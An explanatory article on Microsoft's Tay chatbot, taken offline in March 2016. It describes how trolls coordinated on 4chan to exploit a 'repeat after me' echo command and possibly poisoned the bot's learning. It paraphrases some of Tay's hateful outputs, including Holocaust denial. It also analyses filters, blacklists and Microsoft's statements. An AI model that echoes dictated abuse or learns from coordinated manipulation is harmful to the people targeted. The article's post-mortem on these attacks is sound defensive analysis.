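# Microsoft's Tay chatbot: the failure of March 2016 and the lessons the company drew

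## What was Tay, and what happened in March 2016?

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 under the handle @TayandYou. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after users had led it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology. Microsoft has since discussed the case in its work on security and on what it calls responsible AI.

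### The bot and its Chinese model

Microsoft's research division and the team behind its search engine Bing created Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. Tay was meant to entertain, and Microsoft also hoped to use it to "conduct research on conversational understanding". Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) quotes that phrase and the bot's tagline, which said it had "zero chill". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a persona that had a favourite Pokémon, liked electronic dance music and used words like "swagulated". People could also chat with Tay on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. In one of its small games, described in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a user sent a photograph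 and Tay drew a circle round a face and put a caption over it.

The bot's language came mostly from public data. According to Microsoft's web page, quoted by The Next Web, the team anonymised this data and then "modeled, cleaned and filtered" it. Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote further material by hand. Microsoft did not name the data or detail the kind of AI involved, as Vanian noted on launch day in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Much of what outsiders have written about how Tay worked is therefore inferred from its behaviour.

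Microsoft modelled Tay on XiaoIce ("Little Ice"), a Chinese-language chatbot it had launched in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes XiaoIce as a companion with which people form long-term emotional ties. Its makers judged it by the average number of turns in a conversation, which was 23 by 2018. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) contrasts social chatbots, which take their time and bring up new topics, with assistants such as Siri, which try to finish a task and end the exchange quickly. A 2015 New York Times article, quoted by Santa Clara University, reported that young Chinese people turned to XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart.

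XiaoIce's designers built good manners into its persona from the start. For the version on the messaging service WeChat, they collected the conversations of millions of people and sorted the users into "desired" and not, depending on whether their messages contained things such as swearing or bullying. Most of the desired users were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce a reliable, sympathetic 18-year-old girl. Tay's persona was a year older and much cheekier.

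Lee's apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), gives XiaoIce as the reason for Tay. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using the Chinese bot, and that its success made the team wonder whether such a bot would captivate people as much in a very different culture. The number of users is a little uncertain, though Lee was in the better position to know it. At least one press report of the time gave 40 million as the number of conversations, which would mean far fewer users, and Vanian gave a figure of 15 million people on the social network Weibo alone.

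Culture was only one of the differences between XiaoIce's setting in China and Tay's in America. The XiaoIce sessions that Zhou and colleagues print are one-to-one conversations, and one user's span two months. Tay's replies on Twitter were public, and a stranger could screenshot and share any of them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) adds that XiaoIce operated under tighter limits on speech. XiaoIce's uneventful record in China was therefore weak evidence of how Tay would fare on Twitter, even leaving aside differences in taste or humour.

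Microsoft seems to have considered the technology unfinished. Earlier that month, Lee had told a conference that the company was not ready to build XiaoIce's techniques into Cortana, its voice assistant.

### Learning from users, blacklists and filters

On its page, Microsoft promised, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." This could mean two things. One is that Tay kept a personal profile of each user. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay stored a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user shared them. A profile like that mainly affects the replies that one person gets. The other possible meaning is that what people wrote to Tay after its release would change its later replies, including its replies to others. Tests before launch can't examine how users will change a bot that learns this way.

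It is unclear how much Tay learned from its conversations. Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made an automated scheduling assistant, told Wired that the system probably took in new data all the time, including its own conversations, because otherwise it could not have talked about the day's events. He was making an informed guess as an outsider. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* left open how much, if anything, Tay had "learned" from hateful users.

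Designers have two simple ways to keep such a bot out of trouble, and Tay had at least some of each.

A topic blacklist is a list of subjects to which a chatbot gives a fixed, safe reply. New America mentions that Tay had prepared answers on the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer put in a chokehold in 2014. The weakness of a blacklist is that somebody has to think of each subject beforehand.

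An output filter checks the bot's own text before publication and blocks whatever fails the check. The crudest version looks for banned words. Reports disagree about whether Tay had such a filter. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, concluded that Microsoft had apparently put in no automated filter for specific terms, including racist labels. Sources inside the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay did have some filters for vulgarity. Both could be right if the filters were narrow. Microsoft's web page uses the word "filtered" only for the data that went into Tay before release, so it doesn't settle the question.

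One exchange shows why a bot needs to filter users' messages as well as its own replies. A user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied "It was made up", with an emoji of clapping hands. No list of banned words would catch that reply, but one that included "Holocaust" would have caught the question.

### 23 March 2016

Tay posted its first tweet, "hellooooooo world" with a globe in place of the "o", at 8:14 am US Eastern time. That time comes from *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) gives the matching Nigerian time, 1:14 pm.

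Tay's first exchanges were harmless. When someone asked who had made it, the bot said some scientists in a Microsoft lab had, and added, "They’re what u would call my parents." It told another user that a "fantastic piece of art smells of inspiration", in a tweet that Snopes (2016) preserved. Vanian's report, published at 2:46 pm, still mentioned nothing worse than sarcasm, jokes and a fondness for marijuana.

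At about 2 pm somebody started a thread on Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking the mainstream. They sent Tay messages about Hitler and about Gamergate, an online campaign that had subjected women in the video game world to heavy abuse, and posted screenshots of the replies. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that examined these threads the same week, dates the first one to 11:00, which matches 2 pm Eastern if its times are Pacific, as they appear to be. If they are, a Twitter user stumbled on the echo command, a request that Tay repeat given words, at about 7:50 pm Eastern. Instructions were on 4chan five minutes later, a little over four hours before Tay went offline.

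Some of Tay's offensive posts praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, and one called for genocide, using slurs for Black people and Jews. Others attacked feminism or insulted individual women such as the game developer Zoë Quinn. Tay also posted a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a remark that the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner was not a real woman. The posts were inconsistent. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now". It had also praised Jenner as a hero. The tweets look much more like fragments that the program combined differently from one reply to the next than like the set of convictions that headlines about a Nazi chatbot suggested.

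Microsoft's staff intervened, though it is hard to tell how early. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that the company spent hours deleting the worst tweets. The deletions with a definite time happened on Thursday morning, after Tay had stopped. One tweet disappeared while the Post's reporter was writing about it. According to Know Your Meme, Microsoft was also deleting tweets on Wednesday. Quartz reported that the company also blocked some of the users who had provoked the posts.

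Some evidence suggests that Microsoft staff were adjusting Tay's replies by hand while the bot was still running. Some users had tried for a while to teach Tay to approve of Gamergate, and at one point it answered one of them "i think i do". But it also began to send almost identical answers to anyone who raised the subject, saying that Gamergate "sux" and that all genders are equal. The Washington Post took this as a sign that the team, which included editorial staff, was correcting Tay's behavior. That is a reasonable reading, but the stock answer might equally have been part of a topic blacklist set up before the launch, and the friendlier reply might have appeared because the user's wording didn't trigger it. Exploring Possibility Space treats the Gamergate answer as a built-in rule of this kind.

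The first public notice of the shutdown came in the bot's cheerful voice. Shortly after midnight Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". A banner on its home page said the bot was going offline for a while "to absorb it all", as Hernandez reported in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (2016). On Thursday Microsoft explained that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse the bot.

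### A hundred tweets a minute

By then the account had sent more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute over 16 hours, not counting any messages Tay sent on Kik and GroupMe. Nobody at Microsoft approved the messages individually. Wired contrasted Tay with M, an assistant Facebook was testing at the time, for which humans made the final decision on replies.

Microsoft could have had people check Tay's tweets before they went out. If a reviewer needed five seconds per tweet, or 12 tweets a minute, it would have taken nine people reading without a pause to keep up with the average. If they also had to read the message Tay was answering, and needed ten seconds, it would have taken 17. Busy hours, breaks and shifts would have required more. This would not have been a great expense for a company of Microsoft's size, but it would have had to plan and staff the work before the launch.

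The other way is to slow the bot down. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst quoted by Ingram, suggested at the time that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days and accepted slower responses. With a single reviewer spending five seconds on each tweet, Tay would have posted about 720 times an hour, roughly an eighth of its actual rate, and lost the instant replies that were a good part of its charm. Tay posted too fast for the method Microsoft ended up with, in which staff looked for bad tweets after publication. In the ten minutes it might take to find and delete one, the bot would post another thousand, and people would already have taken screenshots.

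### The return of 30 March

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious use. Five days later, in the early hours of Wednesday 30 March, the account started tweeting again. Microsoft was testing its repairs when Tay "was inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time", according to a company statement quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*.

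This time Tay posted about smoking marijuana in front of the police, then got stuck on one sentence, "You are too fast, please take a rest", which it sent out several times a second. There was no wave of hate speech. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* suggested that the sentence was probably an automatic reply to people who wrote to Tay too often, and that the bot had somehow sent it to itself. Each copy would then have counted as another message and set off the next. The International Business Times reported that Tay was putting its own handle at the start of the messages, which fits this explanation well.

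The handle is also why the audience was so large. Twitter normally showed a reply only to people who followed both the sender and the person addressed. Tay was both, so every copy could appear in the feeds of all its followers, who numbered more than 200,000. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, described feeds that the message had taken over completely.

Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or 280 a minute, nearly three times the first day's average. HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* also reports a few thousand. HotHardware raised the possibility that someone had hacked the account, but Microsoft's explanation seems likelier, since a repeating canned message looks more like a bug than a prank. If Business Insider guessed right, a feature meant to prevent floods of messages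 caused this one, with no troll involved. Apparently nothing in the test setup stopped the bot from replying to itself or limited how many tweets it could send per minute.

Microsoft took Tay offline a second time and made the account private. The bot never returned to Twitter, and in December 2016 the company released a different English-language chatbot, Zo.

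## How did users get Tay to post abuse?

Microsoft never published Tay's design. Lee's apology mentions a "vulnerability" and a "critical oversight" but identifies neither, so most of the evidence is in the tweets, and Microsoft deleted many of the worst. Outsiders disagreed about what kind of program Tay was. Wired wrote that Microsoft had probably trained it with neural networks. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on but offered no proof, called it a search engine.

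Users could have got a bot like Tay to post abuse in three ways. They could dictate it with the echo command. They could teach it to the bot, which would then use it on other people. Or they could ask a question and get an offensive answer that Tay assembled from material it already held. The resulting tweets look much the same, but each method needs a different fix.

### The echo command

flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on a security blog, sets out the steps. A user wrote "repeat after me" and Tay replied that it would do its best. The user then sent a sentence, and Tay posted the same sentence. A screenshot of the last step alone made it look as though Tay had come up with the words. None of this requires a bot to learn anything. It would work on a program with no memory of earlier conversations.

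Dictation is the best documented of the three routes. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to say. flyingpenguin goes further, reporting that dictation was "almost always" the cause among tens of thousands of tweets. But the post gives no count and describes the examples its author published as a non-random sample, so it supports "many" better than "nearly all". Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) reports that some of the offensive tweets were dictated, but not all, and that one of the calls for genocide probably was.

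Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, guessed on his blog Exploring Possibility Space that engineers had written Tay's "repeat after me" command as a fixed rule early in development, when only they were talking to the bot, and that nobody took it out. In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced the command to ALICE, a free chatbot that works from files of hand-written rules. An old ALICE file did have an entry for "repeat after me", but its reply was an instruction to stop playing word games, and when Thomas typed the phrase into a live version of ALICE he got back only dots. ALICE did echo whatever followed "repeat this", but that similarity is weak evidence that Tay's command came from ALICE.

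A fixed rule still seems the most likely explanation, because Tay obeyed the command so literally. Microsoft might have borrowed the rule and failed to remove it before the launch, or written it as another of the bot's small games without thinking about what strangers would dictate.

### Learning from users

Deliberately teaching a bot abuse is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting what a system learns by feeding it chosen material. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, explains that designers train a chatbot to match kinds of question with kinds of answer, and that this training continues after release. Users therefore train the bot to be racist if a large share of their questions are racist and nothing in the design counters that.

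A bot that learns equally from every message learns most from the users who write the most. If such a bot had 1,000 users, and ten of them sent 500 messages each while the other 990 sent five each, the ten would supply 5,000 of the 9,950 messages. So 1% of the users would account for about half of what the bot learned from. They could do this just by sending messages, without breaking into anything or knowing how the program worked.

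It is much less certain that anything like this happened to Tay. The learning that Microsoft advertised may have been only a personal profile of each user. Microsoft promised on Tay's web page, quoted by Wired, that the experience would become "more personalized for you", and on launch day one of the developers told BuzzFeed that Tay got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you" (quoted by Walker, 2016). A statement Microsoft gave after the shutdown, printed by The Verge, comes closer to suggesting that users changed the replies other people got: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Microsoft added that these responses reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with the bot. But a bot that was abusive only to abusive users would also fit that description.

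Some later accounts are more definite. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, write that Tay's main database kept growing as it took in users' conversations. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research and may have had inside knowledge, but they cite no source for the claim. Hammond wrote in MIT Technology Review that Microsoft had designed Tay to reuse users' text in its tweets as well as in personal replies, and he gave no source either.

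Good evidence would be an odd phrase that one user sent and Tay later repeated to somebody who had never used it. In the first version of his post on Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas wrote that text dictated through the echo command entered Tay's language system and came out again in later conversations. After some searching, he found no example of this and withdrew the claim. He also thought that the hours of trolling before anyone found the command had not poisoned the bot.

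His failure to find a pair is only weak evidence that Tay was not learning, because Microsoft was already deleting tweets when he searched, and Tay ran for only about four hours after the instructions appeared on 4chan.

Other bots have gone wrong by learning from their users. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer looked through the logs and found that one vitriolic person had taught it to express hatred of Asians. After a few months of other conversations, the bot was much better, with occasional relapses. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan, Bot or Not?, in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program learned from its conversations and went wrong once the game became popular on Reddit. Learning is therefore a plausible explanation for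 some of Tay's tweets. Microsoft could presumably have checked its logs as the first developer did, but it published no such analysis.

### Material Tay already held

Tay could also produce something offensive from its original stock of public text and staff-written lines, without any troll having taught it to.

During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Guardian picked out this exchange, and The Verge repeated it. Thomas thought the answer looked like a sentence pattern that the program had filled with loosely related words. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. That reply would be just as mechanical,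 but a reader would probably not object to it.

MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes a similar experience on launch day. The reporter teased Tay about failing to choose between the singers Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, and it replied with a remark about Swift and rape. Her article blames nasty tweets in the training data. That may well be right, but she was inferring the contents of the training data from Tay's output.

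Tay's best-known reply that was not an echo is "It was made up", its answer about the Holocaust. According to New America, the program could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations from its original material or from material it processed later. The reply could have come from either source, so it does not prove that Tay learned Holocaust denial from the trolls, who had been sending it messages about Hitler for hours.

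Tay might have produced the reply without learning from antisemitic material. "It was made up" is an ordinary answer to a question about whether something happened, and a bot could have picked it up from conversations about films or gossip. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have had to ask Tay the same question just after the launch, before the trolls arrived, or look up the sources of the reply in Microsoft's records. The exchange proves that Tay could deny the Holocaust without a user dictating the words, but not that users had taught it to.

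### What would have stopped it

Microsoft put Eric Garner's death on Tay's topic blacklist and wrote canned answers about it. Sinders criticised the company for not writing similar answers about rape, domestic violence and Gamergate, though she may have been wrong about Gamergate, because other people received a stock reply on that topic.

Even a long list has gaps. A rule that looks for "Eric Garner" will miss a misspelling of his name or a question about "the man the police choked in New York". Echoed text can also get past the list if the program handles the echo command before it checks the topic. The bot then posts whatever the user dictates instead of the fixed answer. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay worked in that order.

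Filters that look for words can also block harmless text. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a publicly available filter for Twitter bots that rejects any tweet containing a forbidden string of letters, even inside a longer word. Its creator, Darius Kazemi, accepted blocking "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to catch more slurs. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran his own Twitter bot, said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that no finite list of banned keywords would solve the problem. He thought a list of permitted replies would solve it, but would also remove the randomness that makes a bot interesting.

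The main defences work on different routes:

| Defence | Echo command | Learning from users | Material already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks recognisable abuse, if it also checks echoed text | Blocks recognisable abuse | Blocks recognisable abuse but misses "It was made up" |
| Removing the echo command | Stops it | Little effect | No effect |
| Limits per user | Fewer echoes, though one is enough for a screenshot | Reduces the influence of heavy users | Little effect |
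| Reviewing data before the bot learns from it | No effect | Stops most of it, if the reviewers are good | Helps only if they also review the original data |

Removing the command was the easiest of these and would have prevented many of the worst tweets. A limit per user would also help. If the hypothetical bot learned from no more than 20 messages per person, the ten heavy users would supply 200 of 5,150 messages, or about 4%, instead of half. They would need 250 accounts to get back to 5,000 messages, which would be inconvenient but possible for a group that recruits on a message board.

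Limits on messages per user protect a bot fairly well on subjects that everybody talks about, but poorly on rare ones, which include many of the subjects that trolls like. Suppose the limit is five messages each, so that the ten trolls supply only 1% of the total, but all 50 of their messages are about the Holocaust. If ordinary users mention it once in every thousand messages, they contribute about five. The trolls then supply around 90% of the messages on that subject. A reviewer or a topic blacklist would have to cover the rare subjects.

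Hammond mentioned another option in MIT Technology Review: the bot could keep newly learned material out of its public posts. Staff would have time to review the material, but the bot would know less about the day's news. He preferred a bot that could recognise when somebody was playing with it and would name the source of any newly learned "fact" it tweeted. He thought the shame would deter bullies. This seems optimistic, because anonymous users were collecting Tay's worst replies as trophies and some would have enjoyed the credit. Naming sources would still have let everyone see which tweets came from learning.

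### Was it data poisoning?

Security catalogues file the case as "Tay Poisoning", the name used on the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a list of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft helped to create. According to this entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, ordinary Twitter users coordinated to exploit that, and the poisoned data led the bot to generate more "reprehensible material". The entry cites only Lee's apology and doesn't mention the echo command.

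The American research organisation MITRE maintains the matrix's successor, *ATLAS* (2020). Its record on Tay keeps the earlier title but names 4chan users as the attackers and adds the "repeat after me" command. According to *ATLAS*, the attackers messaged Tay on Twitter and used this command to skew the bot's dataset towards racist language. Tay then began to repeat such language, unprompted, to innocent users.

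This account links the echo command to learning, as Thomas did in 2016 before withdrawing the claim for lack of evidence. MITRE revised the record as recently as August 2025, but its references are Lee's apology, the 2019 IEEE Spectrum article and entries in two other databases, none of which contains logs or data from Tay. One of those entries, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, is largely a collection of press reports and doesn't treat the case as poisoning. An automatic classification there puts it under exposure to toxic content and marks the harm as unintentional. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* also states as fact that Tay learned hateful remarks from some users and repeated them to others.

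flyingpenguin rejects this account altogether and calls the echo command a backdoor, comparing it to a payment terminal that still accepts the test cards its engineers used. That fits the dictated tweets much better than "poisoning" does. It doesn't explain the Gervais or Holocaust replies.

The MITRE label could still be partly right. If Tay did add every conversation to its database, each dictated slur would have gone in too, and the echo command would have poisoned the bot as a side effect. People who had done little or nothing to provoke Tay did get foul replies, including the reporter from MIT Technology Review. But she got hers on the first day, and Tay's original data could have produced it, so her case doesn't confirm the last step in MITRE's record. The public evidence establishes that users dictated abuse to Tay, and it makes poisoning a reasonable guess. The difference matters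 because a developer who relied on the label might screen all the training data carefully but leave an echo command switched on.

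## What did Microsoft say had gone wrong, and does the account hold up?

Microsoft explained Tay's failure three times within three days of the launch, and its account of the cause changed each time. The first explanation was a statement emailed on Thursday 24 March, part of which Ingram had quoted by 11:07 that morning. Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist* prints it in full. The company wrote that Tay was a machine learning project and that some of its responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". On this account, Tay was working as advertised by learning from people, and some of them were teaching it nasty things.

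By the end of Thursday Microsoft was blaming "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* includes the full statement, which no longer mentions learning as a cause and calls Tay as much a social and cultural experiment as a technical one. In a post on the Microsoft blog on Friday, Lee called the effort a "coordinated attack" that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He also admitted, for the first time on the company's behalf, that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

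All three versions could be partly true, but Hammond, the Northwestern computer scientist, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016) that Tay had not learned anything or become racist. He thought it had most likely reflected what people told it, probably more than once. Since users dictated many of the worst tweets, the first statement was probably the least accurate of the three, which is not surprising given that Microsoft wrote it within hours.

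A less charitable reading is that the company was looking for someone else to blame. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph, quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, suggested that Microsoft would call the affair a well-meaning experiment and start a debate about hateful Twitter users. Microsoft's second statement fits that prediction well. But its web page had used the word "experiment" at the launch, so the company did not invent it as an excuse.

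### The attack and the oversight

Tay was attacked, and the attack was at least loosely coordinated. Members of 4chan swapped screenshots and passed on the echo command, and *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites a report that users of 8chan, a similar board, did the same. Santa Clara University complained that many news stories ignored this group and treated Tay as a reflection of online conversation in general. Lee was right to insist that there was an attack, but he did not say who the attackers were, as TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* noted.

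The attack does not explain everything. The MIT Technology Review reporter teased Tay about pop singers and got a remark about rape. The reporter thought Microsoft's explanation "may be partly true". Nobody had organised that exchange, or the one about Ricky Gervais and Hitler. Lee's post does not explain offensive replies that users weren't trying to get.

Lee also did not identify the oversight. Hobson (2016), in *The human error of Tay*, guessed that it was "repeat after me". Lee wrote that his team was working on a fix, and a company has good reason not to disclose a vulnerability before fixing it. But if Hobson guessed right, the secrecy protected very little, because instructions for exploiting the vulnerability had been on 4chan since Wednesday evening. The reason for secrecy also no longer applied once Microsoft gave up on bringing Tay back.

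Lee apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and said they did not represent how Microsoft had designed Tay. That is hard to accept for the dictated tweets, since an echo command is meant to repeat a user's words. Microsoft surely didn't intend the slurs, but it apparently built the function that posted them. Sinders made a similar point about Tay as a whole, arguing that its racism was a design flaw and that such flaws are features rather than bugs in software that talks to the public.

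### What Microsoft did before the launch

Lee said the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", conducted extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He gave no figures or results and didn't describe any of the tests, so outsiders have to take most of this on trust.

Microsoft took at least one precaution with Tay, though some critics assumed it had done nothing. It gave the bot canned answers about Eric Garner's death, so somebody on the team had evidently expected users to raise an inflammatory subject. Yet Business Insider said it was clear that the developers had put no filters on Tay's words, and the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) concluded that the company had apparently not expected trolls to try to make the bot offensive.

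Even with extensive testing, the command that made Tay post whatever a stranger typed may have been harder to find than it looks in hindsight. If the times on Thomas's blog are right, Tay had been running for about eleven and a half hours when a Twitter user stumbled on the command. At its average rate, it had sent about 70,000 tweets by then. A study in which 300 volunteers each got 30 replies would have produced only 9,000 replies, and could easily have missed the command.

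This is a better defense of the user studies than of the stress tests. Lee wrote that the purpose of these tests was to make interacting with Tay a positive experience, and people helping with that will mostly just chat. The trolls wanted to break the bot. They started at about 2 pm and the command turned up about six hours later, so a few testers with the same aim might have found it in a day or two. Older chatbots that also repeated users' statements, such as SmarterChild from the late 1990s, which Ingram mentions, would have given them a hint. Lee doesn't mention any testers who set out to make Tay offensive, though he had every reason to if Microsoft had used them.

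### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

Zoë Quinn, one of the women Tay insulted, argued on Twitter that any design team in 2016 that wasn't asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Hammond told the Los Angeles Times he couldn't believe Microsoft hadn't seen the abuse coming.

Critics had precedents to point to. In 2015 Coca-Cola launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and the media company Gawker got it to retweet excerpts from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, as Ingram recalls. Azhar, the technology analyst, told Business Insider that internet users had been pushing this sort of thing to the limit for nearly two decades. There was similar evidence from academic research. A 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, cited by Neff and Nagy, found that people talking to computer agents tended to dominate them, be rude to them and assume they were stupid.

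Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but missed one. His critics usually give this explanation too little credit. No list of possible abuses is complete, and a team that asked Quinn's question would have expected trolls but might not have thought of this command.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, have the most convincing response to it. They accept that the developers may not have anticipated this particular risk, but argue that the developers should have expected that Tay might surprise them and should have reduced that risk before the release. A team can do this without knowing what the bot will do, for instance by having people check its tweets or making it post more slowly. Taking Tay offline after it became abusive was "reactive, not proactive". The programmer and poet Allison Parrish reached much the same conclusion from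 making bots of her own. In a round table in Autostraddle, an online magazine, she said that nobody can write a program whose language is always harmless, so nobody should leave a bot as open as Tay unattended.

Miller and colleagues write that the least a professional should do is have people monitor the bot for its first 24 hours, and that this would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. Monitoring would have done so only if the monitors had approved each tweet before it appeared.

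Their argument also relies on the idea that Tay was learning software, whose behaviour its developers can never fully know. They had argued since 2008 that such ignorance is itself an ethical lapse. With an echo command that works by a fixed rule, however, a programmer can read the rule and see what it will do. If the command was the main fault, Microsoft is more to blame, because ordinary testing could have caught it.

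Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, likewise argued that Microsoft should have known better, because the established state of the art was higher. Darius Kazemi's Two Headlines, a bot discussed in Autostraddle, gives an idea of that standard. It makes jokes by swapping the subjects of news headlines. When Kazemi noticed that some fans were laughing at headlines that put men in dresses, he added a check that guesses the gender of the names and discards such jokes. His task was easier than Microsoft's, because his bot draws only on professional news sites and takes no requests, but he was watching what it posted and decided for himself what it should not say.

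### The argument from XiaoIce

Lee wrote that the team had wondered whether a bot like XiaoIce would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment", which is a question about whether Americans would enjoy Tay. He did not claim that XiaoIce had shown Tay to be safe. Motherboard read his mention of XiaoIce as an attempt to explain how Microsoft had missed Twitter's reputation for abuse, which goes further than his wording does.

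XiaoIce could not have shown that, partly because it had protection that Microsoft did not supply. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) points out that XiaoIce took its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably shut down trolls. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted by Santa Clara University, said that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, because censors would delete the messages.

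Censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it deals with politics more than with bad manners. XiaoIce's designers had found enough swearing and bullying in Chinese conversations to sort users by it, so Microsoft's success in China also came with a warning. Neff and Nagy describe the two bots as functionally similar code and doubt that platform features alone account for the different results. They put more weight on what people imagined the bot was for. Microsoft meant Tay as a fun companion for young people, but many Twitter users had different ideas about what to do with it.

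In Lee's defence, only a trial in America could show whether Americans would like such a bot. But if he thought the new environment was "radically different", he had a strong reason to start with a small trial. Microsoft instead opened Tay to everyone on Twitter on the first day.

### What "full responsibility" covered

Lee wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He accepted responsibility only for a failure of foresight, not for the choice of Twitter, the lack of people checking the tweets or the hours during which Tay kept posting. Miller and colleagues wonder whether Microsoft stopped the bot because its own staff found the tweets offensive or because the public objected. Lee gave no timeline that would settle this.

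Neff and Nagy write that Lee blamed users, and they connect this with a common view that people should use technology properly and as its designers intended. Their criticism is only partly fair, because although Lee put the attack first, he also said that Microsoft should have been ready for it. Bryson gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted it with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had told a symposium that anyone who thought him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency. Compared with Veale's view, Lee's statement was a real concession, and he made it only two days after the launch.

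Much of the press was easier on Microsoft than Lee was. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, analysed 56 stories from Spanish- and English-language news sites. They found that 40% held Twitter users responsible and 17% Microsoft. A third treated Tay itself as the victim, and only 12% named the women and minorities it had insulted. They conclude that the media had adopted Microsoft's version. The figures are consistent with this, but they can't show that the idea came from Microsoft to reporters, who could also have got it from the public threads on 4chan.

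Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues also propose a sensible way to divide the blame, in which users are responsible for the messages they sent and Microsoft has to account for Tay's. On this view, if a user dictates a slur to a bot and the company lets the bot publish it, both have done wrong.

Lee did not say who had approved the release, what risks they had considered or how Microsoft would test its next bot. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malice, but he set no standard for judging that confidence. Vanian remarked at the time that it was unclear what the changes would involve. Anticipating malice better would also not have prevented Tay's unprompted insults. Tay's return on 30 March didn't test Lee's promise, because Microsoft had switched the bot on by accident.

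### Learning in public

Lee ended with a more general defence. He wrote that the challenges of AI are "just as much social as they are technical", a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*. He argued that Microsoft could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that developers therefore have to improve AI with many people, often in public.

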